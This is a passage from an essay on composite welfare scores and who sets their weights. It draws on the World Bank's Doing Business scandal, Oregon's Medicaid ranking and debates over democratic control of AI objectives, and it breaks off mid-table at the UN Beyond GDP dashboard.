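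The rules in Porter's history weren't necessarily bad. A rule that officials can't bend protects the public from favouritism and officials from blame. But the history suggests that a government distrusted by its citizens would be especially keen to let an AI system allocate money by a score.

In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use "commensuration" to mean turning different qualities into amounts of one quantity. The things measured then seem to differ only in amount, and whatever doesn't fit the scale becomes easy to ignore. Espeland had studied a plan for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation, the home of a Yavapai community. Planners compared the options systematically and tried to include the effects on the Yavapai. Many residents replied that their land was not for sale and that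 nothing could be compared with it. To have this attachment counted, they had to let planners put it on a scale, which contradicted their objection.

The government dropped the dam in 1981, after the planners' study, and the procedure may have helped the Yavapai. But officials considered their argument in a form that many Yavapai rejected.

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied global indicators of human rights, violence against women and trafficking for *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016). She found that people who had built earlier indicators had the most say over new ones, and that indicator builders preferred existing data. A small group's early decisions about categories could therefore persist for years and spread to countries that had no part in them. The US State Department, for example, sorts other countries into tiers by their efforts against trafficking, and a country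 in the lowest tier can lose American aid.

### Welfare functions that suit their authors

Porter's officials used numbers to defend themselves, but experts can also use them to win an argument. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) warns that economists sometimes use "a veneer of pragmatism to conflate science with advocacy". He means that they may deliberately choose a social welfare function that justifies the policies they already favour.

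Economists can choose a welfare function themselves because nobody gives them one to use. The US Constitution charges Congress with providing for the "general Welfare" but doesn't define the term. The economist Paul Samuelson thought that society should supply the value judgements and economists should work out what follows, but in practice economists have to guess what society values. Manski says he has done this himself, choosing functions partly because they made the analysis manageable. A reader who sees only the formula can't tell whether its author chose it for convenience, because of evidence about people's preferences or to reach a particular conclusion. In his opening argument, Manski doesn't estimate how often economists choose a function to reach a particular conclusion. The frequency may not matter much, because a convenient assumption that nobody revisits can affect policy just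 as much as a dishonest one.

He gives an example from policing. A common form of cost-benefit analysis adds up what everybody would pay for a policy, and rich people can pay more. Suppose an extra patrol would prevent the same number of burglaries in either of two neighbourhoods with 1,000 households each. Households in the rich neighbourhood would pay $200 each for it, and households in the poor one $50. The analysis values the patrol at $200,000 in the rich neighbourhood and $50,000 in the poor one, so by this measure the patrol should go to the rich one. This in effect gives each rich household four times the weight of a poor one, although the calculation contains no equity weight.

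Economists who defend the method reply that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, and that somebody should study fairness separately. Manski calls this redistribution fictional, and the poor neighbourhood loses its patrol whether or not anyone compensates it.

### Secrecy and concealment in plain sight

Publishing a score's weights, as people who distrust the score often demand, ends secrecy but does not necessarily explain or justify the value judgments behind the weights. Publication would have helped Facebook's users, who learned how many points a comment earned only when internal documents leaked. But most composite scores have no secret weights. The commission led by Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi found that builders often present their weights very openly, but that "their normative implications are seldom made explicit or justified" (quoted by Fleurbaey).

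A trade-off can stay hidden even when the weights behind it are public. UNDP published everything needed to work out that its index valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at fifty-one cents, but it took an economist to do the calculation. Publishing the trade-offs themselves would help readers who can't derive them from the weights.

### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business index had both problems. Its first report covered 133 economies in 2003 and its last covered 190 in 2019, according to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the index's replacement. *Doing Business*, a review by six outside economists (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), describes the method. Local experts described the rules facing an imaginary small or medium-sized firm that obeyed every law, including laws that real firms ignored. Staff turned the answers into 41 figures,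 rescaled each from 0 to 100 and averaged them into scores for ten topics. They then averaged the ten scores with equal weights and ranked the countries.

The staff made value judgements even before they set the weights. They had to decide whether letting a plaintiff have the defendant's movable property seized before trial makes a country better or worse for business. They also had to decide how much this should count relative to whether a court treats a woman's testimony as equal to a man's, because both questions fed into the same score.

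The index's treatment of tax went through every stage of the Birch story. Its founders worried about overregulation of the kind they had seen in centrally planned economies, so they measured the burden government places on firms and largely left out what firms get in return. A lower tax rate therefore earned a higher score. Critics said this encouraged countries to undercut each other. The Bank responded by adding a threshold. Any country where taxes took 26.1 percent of profit or less got full marks, and a formula with an exponent of 0.8 set the scores of countries above that. The Bank took the threshold from the 15th percentile of the data, so it used what low-tax countries happened to charge to decide how low a tax should be before further cuts stop counting as progress.

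A country that taxed profits at 10 percent therefore got the same score as one that taxed them at 26 percent. A government that cut its rate from the worst on the scale to 26.1 percent gained 2.5 points out of 100 on the whole index, no matter what it stopped funding. Anyone who thought 35 percent was a fair tax rate for good roads and courts had to make that case by arguing about percentiles and exponents. The Bank revised its method for the tax topic nine times.

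Meanwhile, people treated the ranking as fact. It made front pages and featured in election campaigns. The Bank's own evaluators counted 681 projects, worth $15.5 billion, that cited the index as justification, used it for monitoring, or aimed to influence it. Some governments resisted sound advice from World Bank experts because it conflicted with the index. Yet the research behind the index was thin. The Bank listed academic papers in support of nine topics, and only one of those papers examined whether countries that improved their score went on to do better.

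Reviewers had criticised the ranking in 2008 and 2013, long before the scandal, and the 2013 panel recommended abolishing it. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *Doing Business under Fire*, the panel wrote that ranking countries "may appear devoid of value judgment" but is arbitrary. Cato conceded that there is no objective way to weight the ten topics, but still called dropping the ranking a grave mistake because the ranking gave reforming governments a target. The Bank's management also wanted to keep it, arguing that the report would lose influence without a ranking and that somebody else would compile one anyway. As Alfaro and colleagues point out, neither reply addresses whether the weights can be justified.

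### The altered data

In June 2020 staff reported that somebody had improperly changed data in two editions of *Doing Business*. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how, and the firm's lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen people. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports their findings.

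In October 2017 the World Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China's support mattered. The final draft of the Bank's *Doing Business 2018* report ranked China 85th, down from 78th. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if Hong Kong's data counted as part of China's, and were told that China would rank 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Another idea was to count only the higher-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have helped competing countries too. A small group then looked for data points open to some "reasonable question", where a change would do the least damage to other countries' data. One concerned a Chinese law on secured lending, about which experts disagreed. The group changed three data points, which raised China's score by nearly one point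 and returned it to 78th. A senior director wrote to Georgieva that he could "live with" this "technical solution".

| | Edition | What staff changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Three data points, on starting a business, credit and tax | 78th instead of 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | More credit for legal rights, less time to comply with VAT | Overtook Jordan as top improver |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | A matching change for VAT | No change in rank |
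| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Three reforms left out | Dropped off the list of top improvers |

Georgieva, who by 2021 headed the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role, in a statement quoted in Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The Fund's board reviewed the case that October and kept her in her post, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

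The staff hid the changes, but they could make them only because the method left so much to judgement. A single point moved China seven places because many countries had nearly equal scores. On average, 14 percent of countries had only one or two experts answering the questions on a topic. The official who left out Azerbaijan's reforms cited the "Uzbekistan Protocol", an unwritten rule that others on the team did not recognise as an established principle. The Bank also earned money by advising governments on reforms, some meant to raise their Doing Business scores. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls that he had already voiced concern about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

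The World Bank (2021) ended its Doing Business report because of hidden changes to four countries' data. It announced the decision on 16 September, the day it released the investigation into those changes. The index's published weights had affected all 190 countries, and the Bank had kept publishing rankings for years after its reviewers called those weights arbitrary.

### A successor without an overall rank

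The World Bank's new index, Business Ready (B-READY), gives no overall score. It scores each economy on each of three "pillars" (regulations, public services, and how efficiently both work in practice) and on ten topics, such as labour and taxation. The Bank then sorts economies into fifths on each pillar and topic. *Business Ready 2025* (2025) covers 101 economies and draws on nearly 5,000 experts and 58,000 firms. The index is due to cover 164 economies by the end of 2026. The Bank also publishes the detailed data and the tools to reproduce the results, and it has put its procedures in writing.

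These reforms address secrecy well, but they have done less to stop people ranking countries. When the index launched, Norman Loayza, who directs the group that produces it, told Reuters, "We actually don't even use the word rank in the report," according to a report carried by ThePrint. A Georgian deputy minister nevertheless announced that his country had come joint fourth out of 101, according to 1TV's *Economy Deputy Minister*, and a Philippine official put his own country 53rd in The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). Both presumably relied on an average of the three pillars. If so, they brought back equal weights without anybody having to defend them. The World Bank makes this easy by comparing groups of economies by their average pillar score in the summary of its own *B-READY 2025 report*.

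The Bank's management had predicted that others would rank the countries if the Bank stopped, and others did. But Alfaro and colleagues expected such rankings to have less influence on the Bank and its clients, which would still be an improvement.

Scoring within each topic also involves value judgements. A rule can earn points for helping firms, for benefiting society or for both, and the Bank decided which rules earn which points in consultation with experts from its own staff and the International Monetary Fund. Restrictions on firing earn no points for benefiting society, because they protect people who have jobs and may harm people who don't. That concern is reasonable, but the Bank still weighs the interests of the two groups against each other when it gives these rules no points. The International Trade Union Confederation condemned the index for ranking labour policies, saying in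 a statement carried by Scoop's *B-Ready* that there is "no shortcut for democratic consultation" on such questions.

### Scores for individual people

A government that scores a person instead of a country can act on the result directly, by refusing that person a loan or a train ticket. The usual example is China, where the State Council announced plans for a "social credit system" in 2014. Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who translates Chinese law, and Vincent Brussee, in a 2022 analysis for the research institute MERICS, both explain that China does not give every citizen a single national score, contrary to many foreign reports.

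China's social credit system is a loose collection of databases, blacklists and local trials, and much of it concerns whether companies obey regulations. The Supreme People's Court keeps a list of people who have not complied with a judgment, usually because they failed to pay a debt. Under the system's best-known penalty, people on this list can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. The penalty can be harsh, but it involves no weights, since a person is either on the list or not. Sesame Credit, which people often confuse with the state's system, is an optional commercial score from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

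Some cities did try composite scores. In Rongcheng, on China's east coast, residents started with 1,000 points. Simina Mistreanu reported in *Foreign Policy* in 2018 that a traffic ticket cost five points and a city award, for example for a heroic act, earned 30. One heroic act could therefore offset six traffic tickets, though it is unlikely that anyone in Rongcheng thought the two were morally equivalent. In December 2020 the State Council told local governments to stop imposing credit penalties that had no basis in law.

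The European Union's AI Act restricts how public bodies and private companies can use AI to rate people or groups over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Article 5 bans such scoring if it leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that predicts benefit fraud from things like a claimant's behaviour on social media or their spouse's nationality. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Since August 2025 the Act has provided for fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

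The ban doesn't cover most scoring. A bank may still use AI to score borrowers on relevant financial data, though the Act regulates this as high-risk. The ban also probably doesn't cover a score like Birch's, which rates a town by its average income and life expectancy and never classifies residents by their behavior. An AI system could use that score to decide where to put every clinic in the region without violating Article 5.

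But the ban helps people who object, because its tests are whether treatment is "unjustified or disproportionate", and a person can argue about that in ordinary language. A claimant who loses a benefit can object without proposing a better set of weights, an option the resident at Birch's hearing didn't have.

### When a formula exposes more than it hides

A strong counterargument is that officials who decide without a formula also make trade-offs, and leave much less evidence of them. Because the World Bank used a formula, reviewers could identify three altered figures and show that they changed China's rank by seven places. If the Bank had published only essays about each country, somebody could have softened a paragraph about China, and no investigator could have measured the effect. Similarly, anyone who reads the policing cost-benefit analysis can find the step that counts a rich household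 four times, whereas a police chief working without a formula could favour rich neighbourhoods for years and attribute those decisions to experience.

Manski also supports writing values down as welfare functions, despite his warning about advocacy. Politicians and academics use words like "equity" in vague and conflicting ways. He argues that writing each meaning down as a welfare function may not end the disagreement but should at least help people see what they disagree about. He would replace a badly chosen function with one that better reflects the variety of what people want.

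Whether a formula exposes or conceals a choice depends largely on who can read it and what happens when they object. Ravallion could work out Zimbabwe's fifty-one cents, but most Zimbabweans had no practical way to do so. The reviewers of Doing Business understood its weights and told the Bank what was wrong, but the Bank kept the ranking. Birch could do better by printing the $1,667 in words beside the score every year, and by letting residents challenge it as too low without proposing another figure. The formula would then make the council's choice much easier to attack than an official's private judgement.

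Letting officials use their judgment instead of a formula is easier to defend when they have to give reasons. If a planning committee meets in public, records why it refused a factory and can be overruled by a court, people may learn more about its priorities than they would from an annex listing a formula's weights. But they would learn more from even a bad formula than from an official who approves factories alone and never explains why.

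An AI system that doesn't use a written formula may be even harder to inspect. A reward model trained on thousands of people's choices also trades health against income, but its rates are spread across millions of learned parameters, and its developers may not know them. Residents could calculate from a composite score's formula how much income it treats as equal to a year of life, but with a reward model they could only estimate the amount by testing it with invented cases.

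## The case for democratic control of value measurement, and the case against

If the price of a year of life in Birch is a political choice, residents can reasonably ask to make it themselves. Under democratic control, the people who live under a score can see its trade-offs, argue about them and change them, directly or through representatives they can vote out. In a 1997 paper that Decancq and Lugo quote, Sudhir Anand and Amartya Sen asked builders to make the judgements behind their weights "as clear and comprehensible as possible" so that the public could scrutinise them. Democratic control goes further than this, because a government could explain its weights clearly and still ignore what the public said about them.

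Four arguments support giving the public control as well. People should have a say in trade-offs that bind them. They know things about their lives that the indicators miss. Their values change, and a formula won't reflect the change until somebody revises it. Public debate also helps people work out what they value, so a measure made without it may record views that nobody has thought through. These arguments are independent, and each faces a different objection.

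### Who chooses an AI system's objective

In *The Political Economy of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) applies the argument about legitimacy to AI. An AI system maximises one measurable objective, but people have many conflicting objectives, so almost anything the system does creates winners and losers. To judge the system as a whole, somebody has to weigh the gains against the losses by giving each person an equity weight, as Ruan and colleagues do in their formula for total flourishing.

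Kasy also suggests working backwards from what a society does to the weights that would justify it. He reads those weights as a measure of whose interests have power behind them.

Kasy (2025) argues in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* that people usually object to an AI system because of its objective, not because it fails to achieve it. He gives the example of software that screens out job applicants who seem likely to join a union. Making its predictions more accurate would serve the employer better and the applicants worse. He concludes that the people affected need a say over what such systems optimise. Whoever owns the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses the objective in practice, so he wants democratic control of those too. He expects little from voluntary corporate ethics, because a company that maximises profit will act ethically only when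 doing so is profitable.

Kasy's diagnosis is convincing, but it shows only that somebody has to choose an objective. To argue that the people affected should choose it, he adds that self-determination is valuable in itself. He leaves open who counts as affected, asking whether social welfare should include foreigners, future generations and animals. In Birch, future generations can't vote on how the groundwater is used, though today's voters might care about it for their grandchildren's sake.

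In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that many uses of AI don't involve the kind of authority that needs democratic approval. Legislatures, courts and agencies already govern the AI that governments use to exercise authority over people, so extra participation may duplicate their work. Participation also takes time and money, which can give more influence to people who have plenty of both. Himmelreich would rather make existing public administration more democratic.

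His point about authority fits a film recommender much better than a system that decides where to put clinics, because residents can't opt out of that system's decisions. His other points are harder to answer. An elected council could set Birch's weights without holding a town meeting, and that would still be democratic control if the councillors understood what they were voting on. Kasy also accepts that control can work through representatives, so the disagreement with Kasy is smaller than it looks. It is about how much the public has to take part directly.

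### Majorities and the people they outvote

Elected councils and town meetings can both treat minorities badly. Suppose one in twenty of Birch's residents has a lung disease. The rest might vote for a low price on a year of life because they expect to earn the wages while other people die earlier.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think this problem is serious enough to justify rejecting aggregated human preferences as a target for AI. They cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe parents must use physical punishment to raise a child properly. They also calculate that well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find majorities against accepting gay people. An AI system that represented such majorities would support practices that its developers publicly condemn. Kazeev and Phan want developers to set minimum standards that no majority can lower.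 They think the AI should aim to be competent, meaning that its advice works, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful.

The arguments against democratic control count less against public control of a score's weights than one might expect. Above the floor, they leave many trade-offs open, such as growth against conservation, because no external benchmark shows which side is right. The price of a year of life is one of these trade-offs.

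Kazeev and Phan's floor also protects minorities less than they suggest. A score that counted one ethnic group's health at half weight could have an honestly disclosed formula, use accurate data and be lawful under a discriminatory statute. By their own account, gay sex is a crime in 67 countries. They reply that lawfulness means applying rules predictably, not obeying every statute, but a government can apply an unfair rule predictably. Constitutional rights of the kind Nussbaum wanted for her capabilities would protect the one resident in twenty more directly. They would also limit the experts, who can neglect a minority just as a majority can.

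### Making the measure with the people it describes

The woman in Birch who left her job to care for her father has a lower income, and his life expectancy may not have risen, but both think they are better off, which the town's statisticians don't know. In *Democratising Measurement* (2022), Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian argue that people like her should help to make the measure. On Alexandrova's account of mixed claims, any definition of well-being contains a value judgement, and when a measure will guide public policy, she and Fabian want everyone with a stake in it to help make that judgement.

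They call this co-production, and they tried it with Turn2us, a British charity that supports people in financial hardship. Researchers, the charity's staff and people who had been through hardship worked out together what it means to thrive. If academics had written a questionnaire on their own, they would have chosen the concept before asking people for their answers.

The knowledge argument by itself is a stronger case for consulting people than for giving them control. Statisticians could interview the carer, add an indicator for care at home and keep the final decision. But they might instead listen to her and then leave out care at home because no dataset covers it, and a share in the final decision would help her prevent that. Co-production is also much easier for a charity with one fairly clear purpose than for a country whose citizens disagree about what a good life is. Oregon tried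 to put the knowledge and values of a whole state into a formula.

### Oregon ranks its medical treatments

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died that year before private donations could cover a bone marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, an emergency physician and president of the state senate, opposed restoring the funding. He argued that Oregon could cover the many residents who had no insurance if it paid for fewer treatments.

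A 1989 Oregon law created a Health Services Commission to rank treatments from most to least important. The legislature would decide how much to spend and draw a line on the list where the money ran out. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked for the state on the plan, describes the commission's work. The eleven commissioners included five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four representatives of purchasers and consumers. They held a dozen public hearings and about 50 community meetings, asked hundreds of medical specialists how well treatments worked, and commissioned a telephone survey of 1,001 residents.

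The survey supplied the values for the formula. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1992), in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, explains that respondents rated 6 limits on daily life, such as needing help to eat, and 23 symptoms. The scale ran from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. The commission combined these ratings with the specialists' estimates to work out how much each treatment improved a patient's life. In simplified form, it then calculated:

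cost per well-year = cost ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

A gain of 1 is the difference between death and good health, so a well-year is one year of life in good health. The treatments with the lowest cost per well-year went to the top of the list. In *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991), the physician David Hadorn gave the commission's figures for two of them.

| | Capping a tooth | Surgery for appendicitis |
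|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality of life | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Years the gain lasts | 4 | 48 |
| Well-years | 0.32 | 46.6 |
| Cost | $38.10 | $5,744 |
| Cost per well-year | $119 | $123 |

The tooth cap ranked slightly higher than the operation, and the arithmetic is correct. For the price of one operation, the state could cap 151 teeth, and the small gains would add up to about 48 well-years, a little more than the operation provides. Few people would agree with the formula's implication that capping 151 teeth is better than saving somebody from dying of appendicitis.

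The commissioners didn't agree either. According to CancerNetwork, their chair called the first list "disastrous" and said the computer had made diaper rash a top concern. The commissioners dropped the formula and ranked 17 broad categories instead. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that hardly help last. They ranked the treatments within each category by effectiveness and cost, then moved individual items "by hand" wherever the result still looked wrong. The *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* reports that commissioners adjusted about 75 percent of the lines by hand for the list that took effect in 1994.

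The 1991 version had 709 lines. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the legislature increased Medicaid spending by 10 percent and funded items 1 through 587, so surgery for a slipped disc, at number 588, was not covered.

### What Oregon's public contributed

*Priority setting in health care* (Sabik and Lie, 2008) places the hearings, meetings and survey before the first ranking, so the public's answers had gone into the list that everybody rejected. That order doesn't fit the story, which people sometimes tell, that public meetings corrected a bad formula. Sabik and Lie say the commission abandoned the list because of a public outcry, while DiPrete and Coffman say the list contradicted the judgement of every commissioner. On either account, people noticed the mistake when they saw actual treatments in order, not when they were rating symptoms over the telephone.

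Poor data also contributed to the failure. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the order of treatments on each list with two sets of cost-effectiveness estimates, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| List | Oregon's own estimates | Estimates in published studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | +0.99 | −0.08 |
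| 1991 | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| 1992 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| 1993 | −0.03 | +0.24 |

The first list followed Oregon's estimates almost perfectly, but those estimates were unrelated to what economists had found elsewhere. The commissioners' judgement came closer to the published evidence than their formula did. Oregon's experience is weak evidence against cost-effectiveness formulas in general, because a formula with better data might have produced a much more sensible list.

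The revised list had different faults. Residents had each spent 30 to 40 minutes on the telephone giving ratings, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that the benefits calculated from those ratings had little influence on the order. The commissioners decided most of the ranking by their own judgement. The philosopher Norman Daniels pointed out in 1991 that the people at the community meetings were mostly white, well educated and fairly well off, and that few were on Medicaid. Al Gore, then a senator, attacked Oregon for rationing care to its poorest women and children. These are the most serious criticisms under the legitimacy argument, because most of the people who made the trade-offs would never have to live with them.

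The federal government raised the problem that a majority's views can disadvantage a minority. Its lawyers thought the survey might have brought prejudice against disabled people into the ranking, in breach of the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Californian scale that Oregon had adapted shows how this could happen. It takes 0.06 off each year for somebody who uses a wheelchair without help, so a treatment that saved people's lives but left them in a wheelchair would produce 6 percent fewer well-years than one that restored them to full health. The 17 categories had a similar effect, since they ranked saving a life with full recovery above maternity care, and saving a life without full recovery below it.

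Oregon had to remove the survey results. DiPrete and Coffman write that the commissioners didn't think their method was biased, and that they then relied even more on their own judgement. So a rule meant to protect a minority from the public's ratings gave more power to eleven people who weren't elected to the commission.

The plan still did considerable good. The share of Oregonians without insurance fell from 17 percent in 1992 to 11 percent in 1997. The list saved only an estimated 2 percent of spending in its first five years, and a cigarette tax and a move to managed care paid for most of the expansion. DiPrete and Coffman, who are hardly neutral, report strong public support throughout, and years of open argument plausibly made the tax easier to pass.

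### When people reject their own answers

If residents' ratings produce a list that the same residents would reject, it isn't clear whether a democratic government should follow the ratings or the rejection. Hadorn blamed the formula, arguing that adding up small benefits ignores the special duty people feel to rescue someone whose life is in danger. On this view, the reaction to the tooth cap was a moral judgement that the survey had not covered.

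Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, questioned the reaction as well as the ratings. They describe an earlier experiment with two road safety programmes, one that would save 100 lives for $55 million and another that would save 30 lives for $12 million. Most people chose the first. Others were asked how many lives the expensive programme would need to save to be equally attractive, and they usually gave a figure above 100, which implies that they preferred the cheaper one. People seem to look mainly at the most prominent feature, here the number of lives, when they choose, but pay more attention to cost when they have to supply a number.

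Baron and Ubel tested whether the same thing happens with a list like Oregon's. They asked 70 people online to rate how much good 16 treatments did, taking cost into account. The treatments ranged from wart removal to liver transplants. They then showed each person the treatments ranked by that person's own ratings and asked whether any were in the wrong place. Forty-seven people wanted changes, and they tended to move the more expensive and more beneficial treatments up, even though the list showed the costs. The tendency was weak, with an average correlation of about 0.1 between a treatment's cost and the wish to move it up, so it can't explain most of the changes people asked for.

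The ratings are also distorted. In a study that Baron and Ubel cite, people rated life with a harmless cyst on the hand at 92 on a scale from death at 0 to perfect health at 100. This makes the cyst about a twelfth as bad as death, which nobody believes. The tooth cap's gain of 0.08 was the same size as the cyst's loss. If the true gain were a tenth of that, the cap would cost about $1,190 per well-year and rank far below the appendicitis operation under the same formula.

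When answers depend this much on the question, whoever writes it has a lot of power. This is a good objection to governing by survey, but a weaker one to public debate, where somebody can point out that the cyst's rating makes no sense or that 151 people would go without a tooth cap. It also counts against experts who prefer to set the weights themselves, since they usually have to get them from a survey or their own intuitions, and both can depend on framing. A council that wanted to know what Birch's residents think a year of life is worth could ask them in several ways, show them where their answers conflict, and let them reconsider.

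### Revising values and keeping commitments

Oregon has revised its list every two years. The commission moved cochlear implants up when evidence of their results improved, and added services for physician-assisted suicide after it became legal there in 1997. In 2006 the commission rebuilt the whole ranking. Treatments that save a life with full recovery had been the top category in 1991, but the new ranking put treatment of fatal conditions sixth out of nine, well below prevention.

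The new method was another composite score:

score = category weight × sum of five impact ratings × effectiveness × need for medical services

The impact ratings cover factors such as healthy years of life and suffering. Prevention has a category weight of 95 and treatment of fatal conditions has 40, so a preventive service scores more than twice as much as a treatment for a fatal condition that rates equally on everything else. The commission adopted this formula sixteen years after rejecting an earlier one, and it kept the right to overrule the formula. The State of Oregon describes its present method in much the same way, including the hand adjustments at the end.

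An AI system still maximising the 1991 priorities would now be working towards a ranking that Oregon no longer wants. Not all of the changes in the ranking came from a change in values, however. The commission gave a largely factual reason for putting prevention higher, which was that early care avoids later illness and death. A system that learned from new evidence could have made that change without a debate, but not the change on assisted suicide, because no medical finding shows whether a state should allow it.

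There are also good reasons to stop people from revising some choices whenever they like. Before an election, a government may be tempted to cut interest rates to boost the economy quickly and leave the inflation to its successor. This is why many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear harm to growth or employment. Birch's council could be similarly tempted to lower the price of a year of life when a factory offers 300 jobs.

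But central banks usually don't choose their own goals. The British government sets the inflation target, currently 2 percent, and the Bank of England decides which interest rate will achieve it. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate only when they can state a clear goal and society's preferences are fairly settled. He would not let unelected officials make major choices about values or about who gets what. Setting the weights in a composite score requires such choices.

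In Oregon, the elected legislature decides how much money to spend, and an unelected commission ranks treatments by priority. OregonLaws' *ORS 414.690* requires the commission to involve the public through open meetings and forbids other state agencies to alter the list. DiPrete and Coffman add that the legislature can't change the priorities either. This makes it harder for a lobby for one disease to get its treatments moved up the list, but voters who disagree with the ranking can't vote the commissioners out. A legislature that approved the weights itself and then left them unchanged for a fixed term would get much of the same protection against lobbying, and voters would know whom to hold responsible.

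### Values that people form by arguing

Public discussion can change what people value, which was one of Sen's reasons for rejecting a fixed list of capabilities. His example in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) is family size in the Indian state of Kerala, where the fertility rate had fallen to 1.7, below China's 1.9, without compulsion. He credits wide public discussion of how large families affect communities, and especially young women's lives, with changing people's idea of a happy family. A survey taken before that discussion would have recorded a preference for more children, and a system that maximised the survey result would have served a value that people were about to give up.

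Kerala alone can't show how much discussion contributed, because its women were also unusually well educated, as Sen often stressed. Discussion can also make views worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described how groups of like-minded people tend to end up with a more extreme view than most members held at the start. That is a reason to bring together people who disagree, though they won't necessarily reach a better view.

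On technical subjects, the group may mainly repeat the opinions of whoever briefs it. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, point out that ordinary citizens have useful intuitions about whether to declare war but far fewer about how much capital a regional bank should hold. They expect a panel on a subject like bank capital to follow the most persuasive expert framing. Weighing health against income seems closer to the question about war. Residents need experts to tell them how many years of life they would lose because of the plant, but once they know, an expert has no special authority on whether the wages are worth that loss.

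### If an AI could predict the result

Frazier and Reddie propose comparing AI models' reasoning with the public's before governments buy them. A randomly selected panel would study hypothetical cases and give its decisions and reasons. The models would get the same material, and those that reasoned most like the panel would have an advantage in procurement. A model that reached the panel's conclusion for reasons the panel rejected would lose marks. Frazier and Reddie admit that this rewards similarity to the public even when the public is wrong, and that developers would start training for the test. They mean the scores to inform officials, who could still decide that a model's difference from public opinion was justified.

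Suppose a later system passed every such test. Within seconds and at no cost, Birch's council could get an exact prediction of what residents would decide after weeks of informed debate. The knowledge argument would then give the council no reason to hold the debate, because the prediction would already reflect everything the carer could say. The argument from changing values would give it no reason either, because the system could update its prediction every morning.

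Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, consider a similar system that correctly identifies which scientific questions the public would want studied. They compare it to a machine that can predict an election with certainty. The prediction would not replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from citizens having deliberated and voted. Similarly, a surgeon may act on a good guess about what an unconscious patient would want, but she must ask a patient who is awake, however sure she is of the answer.

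This reply works only for people who value taking part for its own sake. Someone who supports democracy only because it tends to produce good decisions could accept the machine's announcement and be glad to save the cost of the election. Delay can also do harm. If a debate about hospital funding takes six months, some patients may die waiting for a result the system could have given at once.

Even so, a prediction doesn't give residents the chance to work through the arguments themselves, as a debate would. Suppose most people in Birch would now accept $2,000 for a year of life, but would insist on $4,000 after six weekends of discussion. If the system applies the $4,000 figure immediately and turns down the plant, it overrules residents' current views on the basis of views they don't yet hold. The council could publish the arguments that would have persuaded them, but residents would still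 have to read, test and answer those arguments, which would amount to having the debate.

There may also be no single result to predict. The outcome of a discussion can depend on who speaks first, which expert gives the briefing and how the chair puts the question. If 60 out of 100 possible panels would approve the plant and 40 would refuse it, a perfect prediction is a 60 to 40 split, and somebody still has to choose a rule for turning that split into a decision.

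In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI propose research agendas and handle many routine choices, as long as people set the standards, can say why they accept a proposal and keep real power to reject it. Birch could work in the same way. Residents or their council would debate the weights, and the system would predict what they would say about the thousands of small cases that nobody has time to discuss. The council would also need to put a random sample of those cases to panels of people with the power to overrule the system, because otherwise the council couldn't find out whether the predictions had gone wrong.

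## Alternatives to a single score and their costs

Birch's council could give up the single score to avoid fixing one set of weights. It could instead publish a dashboard, calculate several scores, count the people who fall below a minimum or let residents set their own weights. AI researchers also have methods for pursuing several goals at once. Each of these alternatives improves on a composite score in some way, but somebody still has to make choices that affect the result.

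### The United Nations dashboard

In 2024, UN member states asked for a small set of indicators to complement GDP. In May 2025, the Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposes a four-part dashboard of 31 indicators.

| Part | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
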